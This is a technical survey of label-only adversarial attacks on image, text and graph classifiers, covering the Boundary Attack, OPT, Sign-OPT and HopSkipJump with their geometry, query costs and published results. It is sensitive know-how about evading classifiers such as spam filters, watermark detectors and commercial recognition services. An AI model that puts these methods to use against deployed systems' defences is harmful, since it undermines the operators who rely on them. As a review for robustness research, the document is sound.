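# Decision-based attacks on image, text and graph models, and what transfers between them

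## What an attacker can do with labels alone

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier's label changes although the correct label has not. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, show a picture of a bagel that a neural network labels as a piano after changes too small for a person to notice. A decision-based attack, or hard-label attack, searches for such inputs when the attacker can submit any input to the model but receives only the name of a class, without probabilities.

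The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces adversarial examples back to work on linear spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make them for neural networks using the network's gradients, which requires full access to the model. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first widely used method that needs only labels, and applied it to images. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) extended label-only attacks to text, and *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended them to graphs. How much of an image attack carries over to text or graphs depends on what the attack does with a label and what kind of object it has to change.

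### Classifiers and their boundaries

For an input x, a neural classifier computes a score F_c(x) for every class c, then returns the label f(x), which is the class with the highest score. The scores vary smoothly with the input, but the label stays constant across regions of the input space and changes abruptly where a different class gets the highest score.

The decision boundary is the surface where the model's label changes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines it using a margin S(x′), the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. The model returns the original label where S is negative, the attack succeeds where S is positive, and the boundary is where S is zero. An attacker who sees only labels can observe the sign of S at any point, but not its size.

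That description fits an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the model must return one particular wrong class, which is harder. (The literature also uses "adversarial" more loosely than the definition above. As Brendel and colleagues point out in a footnote, an input counts as adversarial once it meets the attacker's criterion, even if the model's label for it makes perfect sense. A screen of random noise is therefore an "adversarial" version of a cat photograph as soon as the model stops returning "cat". It is a useless one, but it gives the attack somewhere to start.)

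### Four levels of access

An attacker who knows the model's weights can compute the gradient of the training loss for each pixel, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that pixel. The simplest attack that uses these gradients, the fast gradient sign method, shifts each pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

An attacker who sees scores can still approximate those gradients. The attacker queries the model with one pixel value raised by h, queries it again with that value lowered by h, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2h. A standard colour image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, so estimating one full gradient this way takes about 300,000 queries. Better score-based attacks need far fewer queries, usually because they probe in random directions instead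 of pixel by pixel.

A surrogate is a model that the attacker controls and uses in place of the target. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to build an adversarial example, then submits it to the target, hoping it also works there. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in some settings when the attacker combines several surrogates. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that attacks guided by a surrogate degrade badly when its architecture differs from the target's.

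Labels alone are the lowest level of access. Papers disagree on whether surrogate attacks count as decision-based. Li et al. and Chen et al. include them, since an attacker can train a surrogate using only the target's labels. Brendel et al. and NIST keep them separate, which seems the better choice because a surrogate attack assumes that the surrogate and the target fail on the same inputs, and a direct attack does not.

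The term "black-box" is used loosely, especially for graphs. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses it for attackers who receive either labels or scores, and notes that many such attacks also assume knowledge of the model's type. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses it for an attack that makes no queries. The success rates of two "black-box" attacks can therefore come from quite different situations.

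Liu and colleagues argue that the label-only setting is the practical case, since commercial services and medical systems often withhold confidence scores on purpose. The opposing argument is that label-only attacks need many queries. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, that services charge for each query, and that an operator can treat a burst of near-identical inputs as fraud. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which studies defences that detect such bursts, reports that label-only attacks need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. NIST gives a lower figure for recent black-box methods, typically below 1,000. For text, *SEP-Attack* (2026) returns to surrogate models because of high query counts. The threat is therefore realistic to the extent that an attack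 needs few queries, and the query budget should be part of the problem definition.

### Why a label tells the attacker so little

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) explains the difficulty by putting labels into an ordinary attack objective. The objective is smooth when it is computed from scores, so an optimiser can descend it, but labels turn it into a step function that is flat almost everywhere. The nudging trick then fails because the model returns the same label for both nudged images, so the difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the two queries about which way to go.

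Queries become informative near the decision boundary, and in high dimensions the attacker must be very close to it. If an attacker holds a point at distance h from the boundary and tries random steps of length δ, few of the steps may cross. Treating the boundary as locally flat, Chen and colleagues show that the share that cross is at most (2/c)·exp(−c²/2), where c is roughly √d · h/δ and d is the number of pixel values. For an ImageNet image with h at one hundredth of δ, c is about 3.9 and fewer than 3 steps in 10,000 cross, so a hundred queries would very probably all return the same label. When the point is on the boundary, about half the steps land on each side, and the attacker can tell from the labels which way the boundary faces.

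An attacker can easily reach the decision boundary but will struggle to find a point on it close to the original image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that in a d-dimensional input space, a random direction meets the boundary at about √d times the shortest possible distance, provided the boundary is flat enough. That factor is around 390 for an ImageNet image and around 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image from CIFAR-10. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the constants in the theorem are loose for a single direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates this with two-dimensional slices through a network's input space. In a slice along random directions, the boundary is very far from the image.

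The theorem also shows that if the attacker can find the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor drops to √(d/m). A subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions gives a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible. An attack can therefore ignore most of the input space and still find a fairly small perturbation, as long as it searches the subspace well.

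Cheng and colleagues found a way to use labels to measure a boundary distance, g(θ), which is how far one must move from the original input in direction θ before the label changes. This distance usually varies continuously with θ, even when the classifier itself does not vary continuously. The attacker can measure it with a binary search, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the label change. Ten queries narrow an interval to about a thousandth of its length, so each measurement takes roughly ten labels.

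### The problem in general form

Most label-only attacks, whatever the input, are attempts at one optimisation problem:

minimise D(x′, x) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), using at most Q queries to f

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, D a measure of how different they are, and Q the query budget. A targeted attack replaces the constraint with f(x′) = t for a chosen class t. For images, D is normally either the Euclidean length of the change or the largest change to any single pixel value. For text, Maheshwary and colleagues pose the equivalent problem of maximising the similarity in meaning between the two texts while keeping the label wrong. Liu and colleagues use a common variant that fixes the largest permitted D in advance and counts the attack as failed if the query budget runs out before the attack succeeds.

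The formula also implicitly requires x′ to be a legitimate input. This hardly matters for images, but it causes much of the difficulty in attacking text and graph models.

### Pixels, words and edges

An image is a fixed-length list of numbers. Each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, but the steps are so fine that attacks treat the values as continuous. An attacker can therefore blend any two images in any proportion and get another image, so they can always run a binary search between the two. They can also change an image by any small amount in any direction.

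Text allows neither operation. There is no word halfway between "good" and "decent", and texts differ in length. Replacing a single word can also reverse the meaning, and if the correct label changes too, the attack has failed. Attackers therefore choose replacements for each word from a set of synonyms. Maheshwary and colleagues take the 50 nearest words in a word embedding (a table of vectors in which similar words lie close together) and discard those that are a different part of speech. Even so, a twenty-word sentence with 50 substitutes for every word has 51²⁰ versions, about 10³⁴. The word vectors lie in a continuous space, but most points in it correspond to no word.

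A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or people joined by friendships. The usual attack adds or deletes edges, and an edge cannot be partly added or deleted. A graph of 30 nodes has 435 pairs that an edge could join, so there are 2⁴³⁵ possible sets of edges. Nodes also have no natural order, and renumbering them rearranges the table of edges without changing the graph. Graphs therefore have no equivalent of the neighbouring pixels that image attacks often change together. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* proves that its version of the task, distorting a node's neighbourhood as much as a fixed budget allows, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

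For years the standard image classifier was the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so combines nearby pixels first. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which the first image attacks did not cover. Its design comes from language models. It takes an ordinary image, cuts it into square patches (a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels), turns each patch into a vector, adds a learned marker of position, and processes the sequence as a language model processes words. In every layer, a mechanism called self-attention lets each patch draw on all the others, however far apart they are. Apart from the cutting and the position markers, the network has to learn the two-dimensional layout of pictures from data.

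A graph neural network gives every node a vector of features and updates it in rounds. In each round, a node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours, which is called message passing. After three rounds, a node's vector reflects everything within three edges of it. To classify a whole graph, the network then pools the node vectors, for instance by averaging, which makes the result independent of node order. An edge flip changes which nodes exchange messages, and the effect spreads with every round. According to *GAIM* (2024), this recursive scheme is why these networks are sensitive to their input graph.

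### Four steps that most attacks share

Liu and colleagues describe the usual label-only attack on images as two stages, finding a starting direction and then refining it. Splitting those stages into four steps makes it easier to compare attacks on different types of input.

1. Find any misclassified input, however distant. For an image, random noise or a photograph of something else will do. For a text, the attacker swaps in random synonyms until the label changes.
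2. Move it towards the boundary. With images this is a binary search along the line back to the original. With words no such line exists, and the attacker instead puts original words back one at a time while the label stays wrong. This is restoration.
3. Choose a better direction, one in which the boundary lies nearer to the original. Attacks differ most here, from blind random trials to statistical estimates built from hundreds of labels.
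4. Turn the result back into a valid input. For an image this means clipping values that have left the permitted range. An attack that has worked with continuous numbers on a text or a graph must convert them into actual words or edges, and must then check the label again, because the conversion can undo the attack.

Steps 2 to 4 usually repeat until the budget runs out. Some methods merge or skip steps. For example, an attack that works only with real words doesn't need step 4.

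Researchers have not given the four steps equal attention. Liu and colleagues complain that most image attacks refine the third step and take a random start for granted, which severely weakens them when the budget is below 100 queries. In text attacks, the first step has barely varied. *LBA* (2026) follows earlier papers in starting every label-only attack in its comparison with the procedure from HLBB, the genetic search by Maheshwary and colleagues. This is fair to the competing attacks and means that any differences in their results come from the later steps.

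### Two meanings of transfer

In most of the literature on adversarial examples, "transfer" refers to the examples. An attacker alters an image to fool one model, submits the same altered image to another, and often fools that one too. Surrogate attacks depend on this example transferability. *Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) catalogues its varieties. Even the "cross-modality" attacks it covers, in which a perturbation made with an image model defeats a video model, involve the transfer of examples.

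Method transfer means reusing the attack procedure. An attacker can't add a pixel perturbation to a sentence, but can start from a misclassified sentence, work back towards the original and look for a better route, as with an image. Each new target then needs its own search and its own queries. Researchers can test example transferability by submitting finished examples to a second model and counting the successes. An adapted method's high success rate in a new domain is weaker evidence of method transfer, because the parts replaced for that domain may account for all of the success. Checking this requires experiments that remove or exchange one part at a time.

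*Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adopts the formulation of an earlier attack whose algorithm did not fit graphs as it stood. It rejects several black-box attacks from outside the graph literature as unusable because they solve continuous problems, while edges are discrete. But it acknowledges that one of them had already cast the attack as a bandit problem, a standard model of learning from the outcome of repeated trials, which is the framework it uses itself.

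Moving a label-only attack to a new model is much easier than moving it to a new kind of input, because the attack doesn't use the model's internals. Cheng and colleagues ran theirs on gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no gradients to follow, and found adversarial examples within 30,000 queries. Chen and colleagues got similar results on two convolutional networks with quite different structures. Brendel and colleagues caution that the best search directions will generally depend on the domain, the model or both. Image transformers are a test of this because they accept the same pixels as convolutional networks. The older attacks run on them without modification, but it is an open question how many queries they waste.

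## The Boundary Attack on image classifiers

Attacks that fooled classifiers using only their predicted labels existed for years before Brendel and colleagues published the Boundary Attack in 2017. The older methods relied on assumptions that deep networks don't meet. The Boundary Attack drops those assumptions, so it has no guarantee of success, and it relies on a very large number of small random steps.

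### Label-only attacks before 2017

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who sends test messages to an email account and sees only which ones the filter blocks. The filter is linear, meaning it adds up a weight for each word and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message that gets through and gradually changes it towards the spam the attacker wants to send. At each step it undoes one difference between the two messages, or replaces two differences with a single new one, and keeps the change if the message still gets through. They proved that when no change of either kind gets through, the message differs from the intended spam in at most twice as many words as necessary.

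On filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, more than half of the attack's results were within 17% of the best possible. But with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run against one common type of filter took 261,000 queries. Using a list of 1,000 frequent words instead reduced the median to 25,000.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended this to two-class classifiers in which one class forms a convex region (a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points). If the region that passes the filter is convex, the attacker can explore it with a random walk, using a number of queries that grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. If the blocked region is convex, then in the worst case any method needs at least as many queries as there are features, and possibly exponentially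 many when the attacker measures changes by Euclidean distance. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 features, and a deep network's classes need not be convex.

Brendel and colleagues cite both papers as label-only attacks limited to simple classifiers. They cite a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues in the same way, which seems to be a mistake, since Lowd and Meek describe it as assuming perfect knowledge of the classifier.

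The closest ancestors of the Boundary Attack come from digital watermarking, a field that Brendel and colleagues don't mention. A watermark detector classifies images as having a hidden mark or not, and an attacker who wants to remove the mark often sees only that decision. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, trace attacks on such detectors back to 1997. They find that this earlier work already contained most of the techniques later used in decision-based attacks, including the binary search for the boundary, and they cite a 2007 watermark attack that used random directions, as the Boundary Attack does. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, showed nine months before the Boundary Attack that removing a watermark and evading a classifier are the same optimisation problem. By then, watermark designers had already tried to defend against random walks along the boundary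 by adding small indents called snake traps.

So the idea was older than 2017, but Brendel and colleagues could fairly claim the first effective version for deep networks and natural photographs.

### One step of the attack

An untargeted attack starts from noise. The attacker draws every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and draws again if the model returns the original label. A targeted attack can start from any image that the model puts in the target class.

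Call the original image o, the current misclassified image x, and the distance between them d. Each step then goes as follows.

1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, scale the whole set to length δ·d, and add it to x, clipping any value that leaves the permitted range.
2. Project the result onto the sphere of radius d around o. The image has now moved sideways, so it is different from x but no closer to o.
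3. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, move a small distance ε·d straight towards o and query again.
4. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. If the original label has come back at either query, return to x and draw again.

The attack moves sideways because moving an image at the boundary straight towards o would make the classifier label it correctly again. The attack has to find another part of the boundary that is closer to o.

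The rule for drawing candidates is called the proposal distribution. Ideally, it would draw steps as randomly as possible from all those that stay in the pixel range, have relative length δ and reduce the distance by exactly the fraction ε. This is hard in practice, so Brendel and colleagues approximate it with the recipe above.

### Setting the two step sizes

The attack adjusts δ and ε as it runs. If x is on the boundary and the boundary is flat nearby, about half of all short sideways steps should keep the wrong label. This is because every sideways direction is as likely as its opposite, and if one leads further into the misclassified region, the other leads out of it.

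Long sideways steps stay misclassified less often, even on a flat boundary, because the sphere curves back towards o. Maho and colleagues work out the geometry for their own attack. Let ψ be the angle by which the boundary, along the chosen direction, is tilted away from perpendicular to the line between o and x. A sideways step that turns through an angle θ, as seen from o, stays misclassified only if the tilt is in the right direction and θ is at most 2ψ. The Boundary Attack reduces δ if far fewer than half of the steps succeed, and increases it if the share is near half or above.

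The attack adjusts the inward step size, ε, in a similar way, shrinking it when too few inward moves succeed and increasing it when too many do. Brendel and colleagues observe that the boundary usually looks flatter as the image gets closer to the original, so ε has to keep shrinking, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero. By default, Foolbox, the library with the reference implementation, starts both step sizes at 0.01, multiplies or divides them by 1.5 at each adjustment, and ends the run when the inward step falls below 10⁻⁷ or after 25,000 steps.

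Treating the boundary as flat also suggests why the attack is quick at first and then very slow. The factor that Fawzi and colleagues derived for random subspaces implies that an attack on an ImageNet photograph must try at least about 1,500 random directions to get within ten times the minimum distance, about 38,000 to get within twice the minimum, and about 124,000 to get within 10% of it. The real attack needs more because it wastes many of its draws.

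### Results against attacks that see gradients

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 250 images from ImageNet. All the networks were convolutional, so the results give no evidence about image transformers, which came later. For each image, they divided the squared length of the perturbation by the number of pixel values, then took the median over all images as the score. A lower score is better for the attack.

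They compared the Boundary Attack with three attacks that use gradients: the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool, and the Carlini and Wagner attack. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The Carlini and Wagner attack is a much slower optimiser that tries several starting points. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are standard ImageNet networks.

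| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

On VGG-19 the Boundary Attack scored 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, between DeepFool at 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and Carlini and Wagner at 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. Because the scores are squared, the Boundary Attack's perturbation was only about 24% longer than DeepFool's and 29% shorter than Carlini and Wagner's. The Boundary Attack uses only labels, yet it beat the Carlini and Wagner attack, which has full access to the network. However, Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack at its default settings, so the result is better evidence about those settings than about the value of gradients.

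In targeted attacks, by contrast, Carlini and Wagner's attack found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack on all three models tested (5.7 × 10⁻⁶ against 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ on VGG-19). The Boundary Attack needed a perturbation nearly six times as long to force one particular wrong label on VGG-19 as to force any wrong label.

The random walk was fairly stable. Ten runs on the same image ended in essentially two different perturbations of similar size.

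These distances are very small. If the scores refer to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, as they probably do, the VGG-19 figure corresponds to a typical change of about a seventh of one brightness level on the 0-to-255 scale. Ordinary image files round to whole levels, which would erase much of that change. The comparison is therefore a good measure of how close each attack gets to the boundary, but a worse guide to which would do more damage in practice.

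### The number of queries

The Boundary Attack needed about 1,200,000 queries per image on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations, and DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service once allowed, the Boundary Attack would have taken 11 hours per image.

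An attacker who only wants an inconspicuous change can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the model still returned "dalmatian".

Successors that estimate a direction from labels soon overtook the Boundary Attack. According to Maho and colleagues, the number of queries needed fell first to tens of thousands and then to a few thousand. By 2020 they had left the Boundary Attack out of their benchmark because it was less efficient than newer methods. Work on the problem has continued with *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) and *GuidedRay* (2026), which includes a fixed query limit in the attacker's task.

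### A broken defence and two commercial models

Labels are harder for a defender to hide than gradients. Defensive distillation, for example, seemed to cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The defender trains a second network on the outputs of a first, with all scores divided by a constant called the temperature, then sets the temperature back to 1 for use. This pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients of the loss vanish. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that the protection disappears if the attacker uses the raw scores instead.

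Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which one is highest, so distillation gives no protection against an attack that uses only labels. On MNIST, distillation raised the Boundary Attack's score only from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³, while the fast gradient sign method failed completely against the distilled model. On CIFAR-10 the score rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Brendel and colleagues call the perturbations "fairly similar" in size. That is a bit generous for CIFAR-10, where the perturbations were about 50% longer with distillation, though still tiny.

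Brendel and colleagues also attacked two models sold by Clarifai, one that recognised over 500 brands and another over 10,000 celebrities. They cropped photographs to squares, shrank them to 100 × 100 pixels, and gave the attack only the top-ranked name, although the service also returned confidence scores. The attack succeeded if the model returned a different name or none.

These models were harder to fool. A few images, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, needed changes as small as those on ImageNet networks, but most scores were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise. Brendel and colleagues present five examples per model and no success rate. The examples show that the attack could work on a commercial system the researchers knew nothing about, but give little indication of how often it would succeed.

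### Which parts are general

Brendel and colleagues argue that an attacker can use almost any adversarial criterion, the test that decides whether an altered input counts as a success, as long as they can find one input that passes to start from. The criterion might be that the right class is missing from the model's top five or, for speech recognition, that the transcript contains enough wrong words. This follows from the algorithm, which uses the criterion only as a yes-or-no answer. Their experiments, however, covered only misclassified images.

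Brendel et al. expected the best proposal distribution for the Boundary Attack to vary between domains and models. Plain Gaussian noise worked surprisingly well on every vision task they tried, but they suggested that an attack could do better by learning its proposal distribution or by taking into account which recent steps had succeeded.

Later experiments support the caution even within images. *Guessing Smart* (2018) reports that in pure random guessing, with 1,000 queries per image, smooth, cloud-like noise gave perturbations 63% smaller than Gaussian noise. Maho and colleagues found something similar when they changed the random directions in their attack. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the average distance was 17.2 with ordinary pixel noise and 9.9 with coarse patterns built from blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. But coarse patterns spanning the whole image, with the same share of frequencies,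 gave 21.2, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the gain.

The Boundary Attack accepts or rejects each candidate by its label, which works for any input the model can classify. But it generates candidates by scaling and projecting Gaussian noise, which also requires inputs that can be adjusted as finely as pixels, so this step doesn't work on words or graph edges.

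## Estimating a direction from labels: OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that brings back the original label, even though a step in the opposite direction would probably have kept the wrong label. OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, three attacks from 2018 and 2019, instead combine the labels from many small trial steps to estimate a direction before moving.

### OPT measures the boundary distance

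Cheng and colleagues built OPT on the boundary distance g(θ). For an original image o and a direction θ of length ‖θ‖, g(θ) is the smallest λ above zero for which

f(o + λ·θ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(o)

OPT looks for the direction with the smallest g, and the adversarial example is the point at that distance in that direction.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, x and y. The original is at (0, 0), and the label changes wherever 3x + 4y ≥ 10. In direction (1, 0), the attacker reaches the boundary at (3.33, 0), so the boundary distance is 3.33. The nearest boundary point is (1.2, 1.6), at distance 2 in direction (3, 4). The attacker must get from the first direction to the second using only labels.

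A ray can cross the boundary more than once, so a binary search alone might settle on a crossing further out than the first. OPT therefore first moves along the ray in small equal steps until the label changes, then runs the binary search inside the last step. Later measurements take fewer queries because each new direction differs only slightly from the previous one. The attacker starts at the last known distance, moves out or in by 1% at a time until the label changes, and searches that short interval.

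Once g is a number that the attacker can measure, standard methods for minimising a function without a formula apply. OPT draws a random vector u, measures g at θ and at θ + βu with β = 0.005, and forms

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β · u

This vector points along u if the boundary distance grows in that direction, and against u if it shrinks. The attacker averages 20 such vectors, moves θ in the direction opposite to the average, and tries several step lengths. In the two-pixel example, g is 3.33 for (1, 0) and 2.96 for (1, 0.1), so the attacker would turn upwards. But each value of g takes ten or more queries, so the attacker uses a few hundred on one estimate before moving θ.

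Cheng and colleagues proved that OPT gets close to a point where the gradient of g is zero in a number of iterations roughly proportional to d, the number of pixel values. The proof assumes that g is smooth and that the binary searches are accurate enough. Such a point may be only a local minimum. Also, g isn't always smooth, because it jumps where a ray just misses a bulge in the boundary. OPT was still the first label-only attack on such models with a guaranteed convergence rate.

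In the OPT paper's experiments on ResNet-50, OPT reached an average distance of 3.11 after about 237,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after about 261,000. The gain was clearer on MNIST, where OPT reached 1.05 after 52,000 queries and the Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, OPT ended slightly worse than the Boundary Attack.

The same experiments confirm that default settings had weakened Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack in its comparison with the Boundary Attack. When Cheng and colleagues tuned one of the gradient attack's constants separately for each image, it beat both label-only attacks on all three datasets.

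### Sign-OPT asks for one label per direction

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) still minimises the distance to the boundary but no longer measures it for every trial direction. To compare a nearby direction with the current one, the attacker needs only the sign of the difference between their boundary distances, which takes one query. The attacker queries the point along the new direction at the current direction's known boundary distance. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is nearer in the new direction. If it returns the original label, the boundary is further away, provided each ray crosses the boundary only once in the neighbourhood.

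In the example, the attacker knows that direction (1, 0) has distance 3.33 and tests (1, 0.1). The point at length 3.33 in that direction is about (3.32, 0.33), where 3x + 4y is 11.3, so the label has changed and the new direction is better. The mirror-image direction, (1, −0.1), gives 8.6 at the same length, so the label hasn't changed and that direction is worse.

Each trial vector u then counts with a weight of +1 or −1:

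ĝ = (1/Q) · Σ sign(g(θ + εu) − g(θ)) · u

The attacker updates θ to θ − ηĝ, where η is a step size, and measures the boundary distance itself only when choosing η and after each update. In the example, both trials above favour turning upwards. A step of length 1 changes the direction from (1, 0) to (1, 1), whose boundary distance is 2.02, within about 1% of the minimum.

The one-query test doesn't measure the size of each improvement, but it uses so few queries that the attacker can run many more trials. Sign-OPT uses 200 per estimate, a number that Cheng, Singh and colleagues found by tuning on a few examples. They also tried a more elaborate method that treats each label as a constraint and solves for the vector that satisfies them all, but it performed about the same. When they added the one-query test to a different optimiser, that optimiser also needed far fewer queries, so most of Sign-OPT's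 improvement seems to come from the test. Attacks on graphs later reused it.

Sign-OPT also has a convergence theorem, but the theorem only weakly explains the results. The bound on the remaining gradient is proportional to √d/√T + d/√Q after T iterations with Q trials each. For an ImageNet image and Q = 200, the second term is over 10,000 before multiplying by any constants, and more iterations don't reduce it.

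### HopSkipJump's weighted average

HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, estimates the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary at z, the boundary point the attacker has reached. The margin S is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. It is zero at z, and its gradient ∇S(z) is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the misclassified region. From each label, the attacker learns the sign of S at the queried point, written φ, which is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the original one.

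For a short step of length δ in a random direction u,

S(z + δu) ≈ S(z) + δ·⟨∇S(z), u⟩ = δ·⟨∇S(z), u⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive if the two vectors point broadly the same way. The label therefore reveals whether u leans towards the gradient or away from it. If the attacker multiplies every u by its own φ, all the vectors end up leaning towards the gradient. Their components along the gradient add up, and the rest point in random directions and tend to cancel. The average of φu is the basic direction estimate.

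HopSkipJump refines this by subtracting the mean label φ̄ over the B trials:

estimate = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ − φ̄) · u

Subtracting the mean matters because a binary search never stops exactly on the boundary. Suppose z lies slightly inside the misclassified region, so that 90 of 100 trial steps keep the wrong label and 10 bring back the original one. The mean is then 0.8, so each of the 90 common labels gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the 10 rare ones gets −1.8. The rare labels carry more information about where the boundary is, and each counts nine times as much as a common one. If all the labels agree, every weight is zero, whereas the basic average would return a random direction. Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean reduces the variance of the estimate whenever the labels are uneven enough.

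In iteration t, the attacker runs a binary search back towards the original to reach the boundary, estimates the direction from 100·√t trials, and steps that way. The step length starts at the current distance divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the model mislabels the new point.

If four trial steps from (3.33, 0) in the example happen to go right, up, left and down, the first two keep the wrong label and the last two don't. The estimate therefore points along (1, 1), about 8 degrees from the true perpendicular, (3, 4). A step of length 3.33 in that direction leads to (5.69, 2.36), and the binary search back towards the original stops at (2.15, 0.89), so one iteration reduces the distance from 3.33 to 2.32.

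The estimate is much less accurate on real images. On a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true perpendicular is typically about √(2B/πd) when B is much smaller than d. For 100 trials on an ImageNet image, this is 0.02, an angle of almost 89 degrees. That cosine is still ten times the typical size for a single random direction, and the estimate nearly always points to the correct side of the boundary.

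### When the estimate is reliable

The guarantee for HopSkipJump's estimator concerns its average over infinitely many trials. That average points along the true gradient under these conditions:

- The random directions cover all orientations evenly. Otherwise the sideways components don't cancel, and the estimate tilts towards the directions that the attacker tries most often.
- The point z lies on the boundary.
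- The margin S is smooth near z, meaning that its gradient changes gradually.
- The radius δ shrinks towards zero, so that the boundary looks flat at the scale of the trial steps.

For a finite radius δ, the theorem guarantees that the cosine between the average estimate and the gradient is at least 1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8‖∇S‖²), where L limits how fast the gradient of S can change. This bound depends on the product δd, so the radius has to shrink in proportion to 1/d as images get larger. But if δ is small compared with the remaining gap to the boundary, nearly all labels agree. HopSkipJump therefore needs a very precise binary search to get close enough to the boundary, which takes about 26 queries on an ImageNet image.

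At a distance of 10 from the original image, the resulting trial step is only about 0.00007 long, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing a single pixel value by one brightness level is a step of 0.004. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would therefore round away nearly all of these trial steps, and an attacker would have to use longer ones, for which the guarantee is weaker.

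Chen and colleagues also prove that the attack as a whole converges to a point where no small move along the boundary helps, but only for a model with two classes and an attacker who knows the exact gradient. The proof also requires step lengths that fall as t^(−q) with q strictly between ½ and 1, while the attack uses exactly ½, so there is no convergence proof for HopSkipJump as people run it.

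HopSkipJump also works outside the conditions of its theorems. Chen and colleagues used it to attack a random forest, a collection of decision trees, after converting every pixel of the MNIST digits to pure black or white. This model has no gradient. With the cut-off at half brightness, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 within 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. This is encouraging for reusing the method elsewhere, but the attacker could still move freely in every direction. Text attacks that borrow the estimator can move only towards available synonyms.

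Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump estimate directions in similar ways, since both add up random vectors with signs taken from labels. Sign-OPT places all its trial points at the same distance from the original, so it estimates only which way to turn the search direction, while HopSkipJump scatters them around the boundary point. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found that the two used similar numbers of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended with an adversarial example closer to the original.

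### Distances in the original papers

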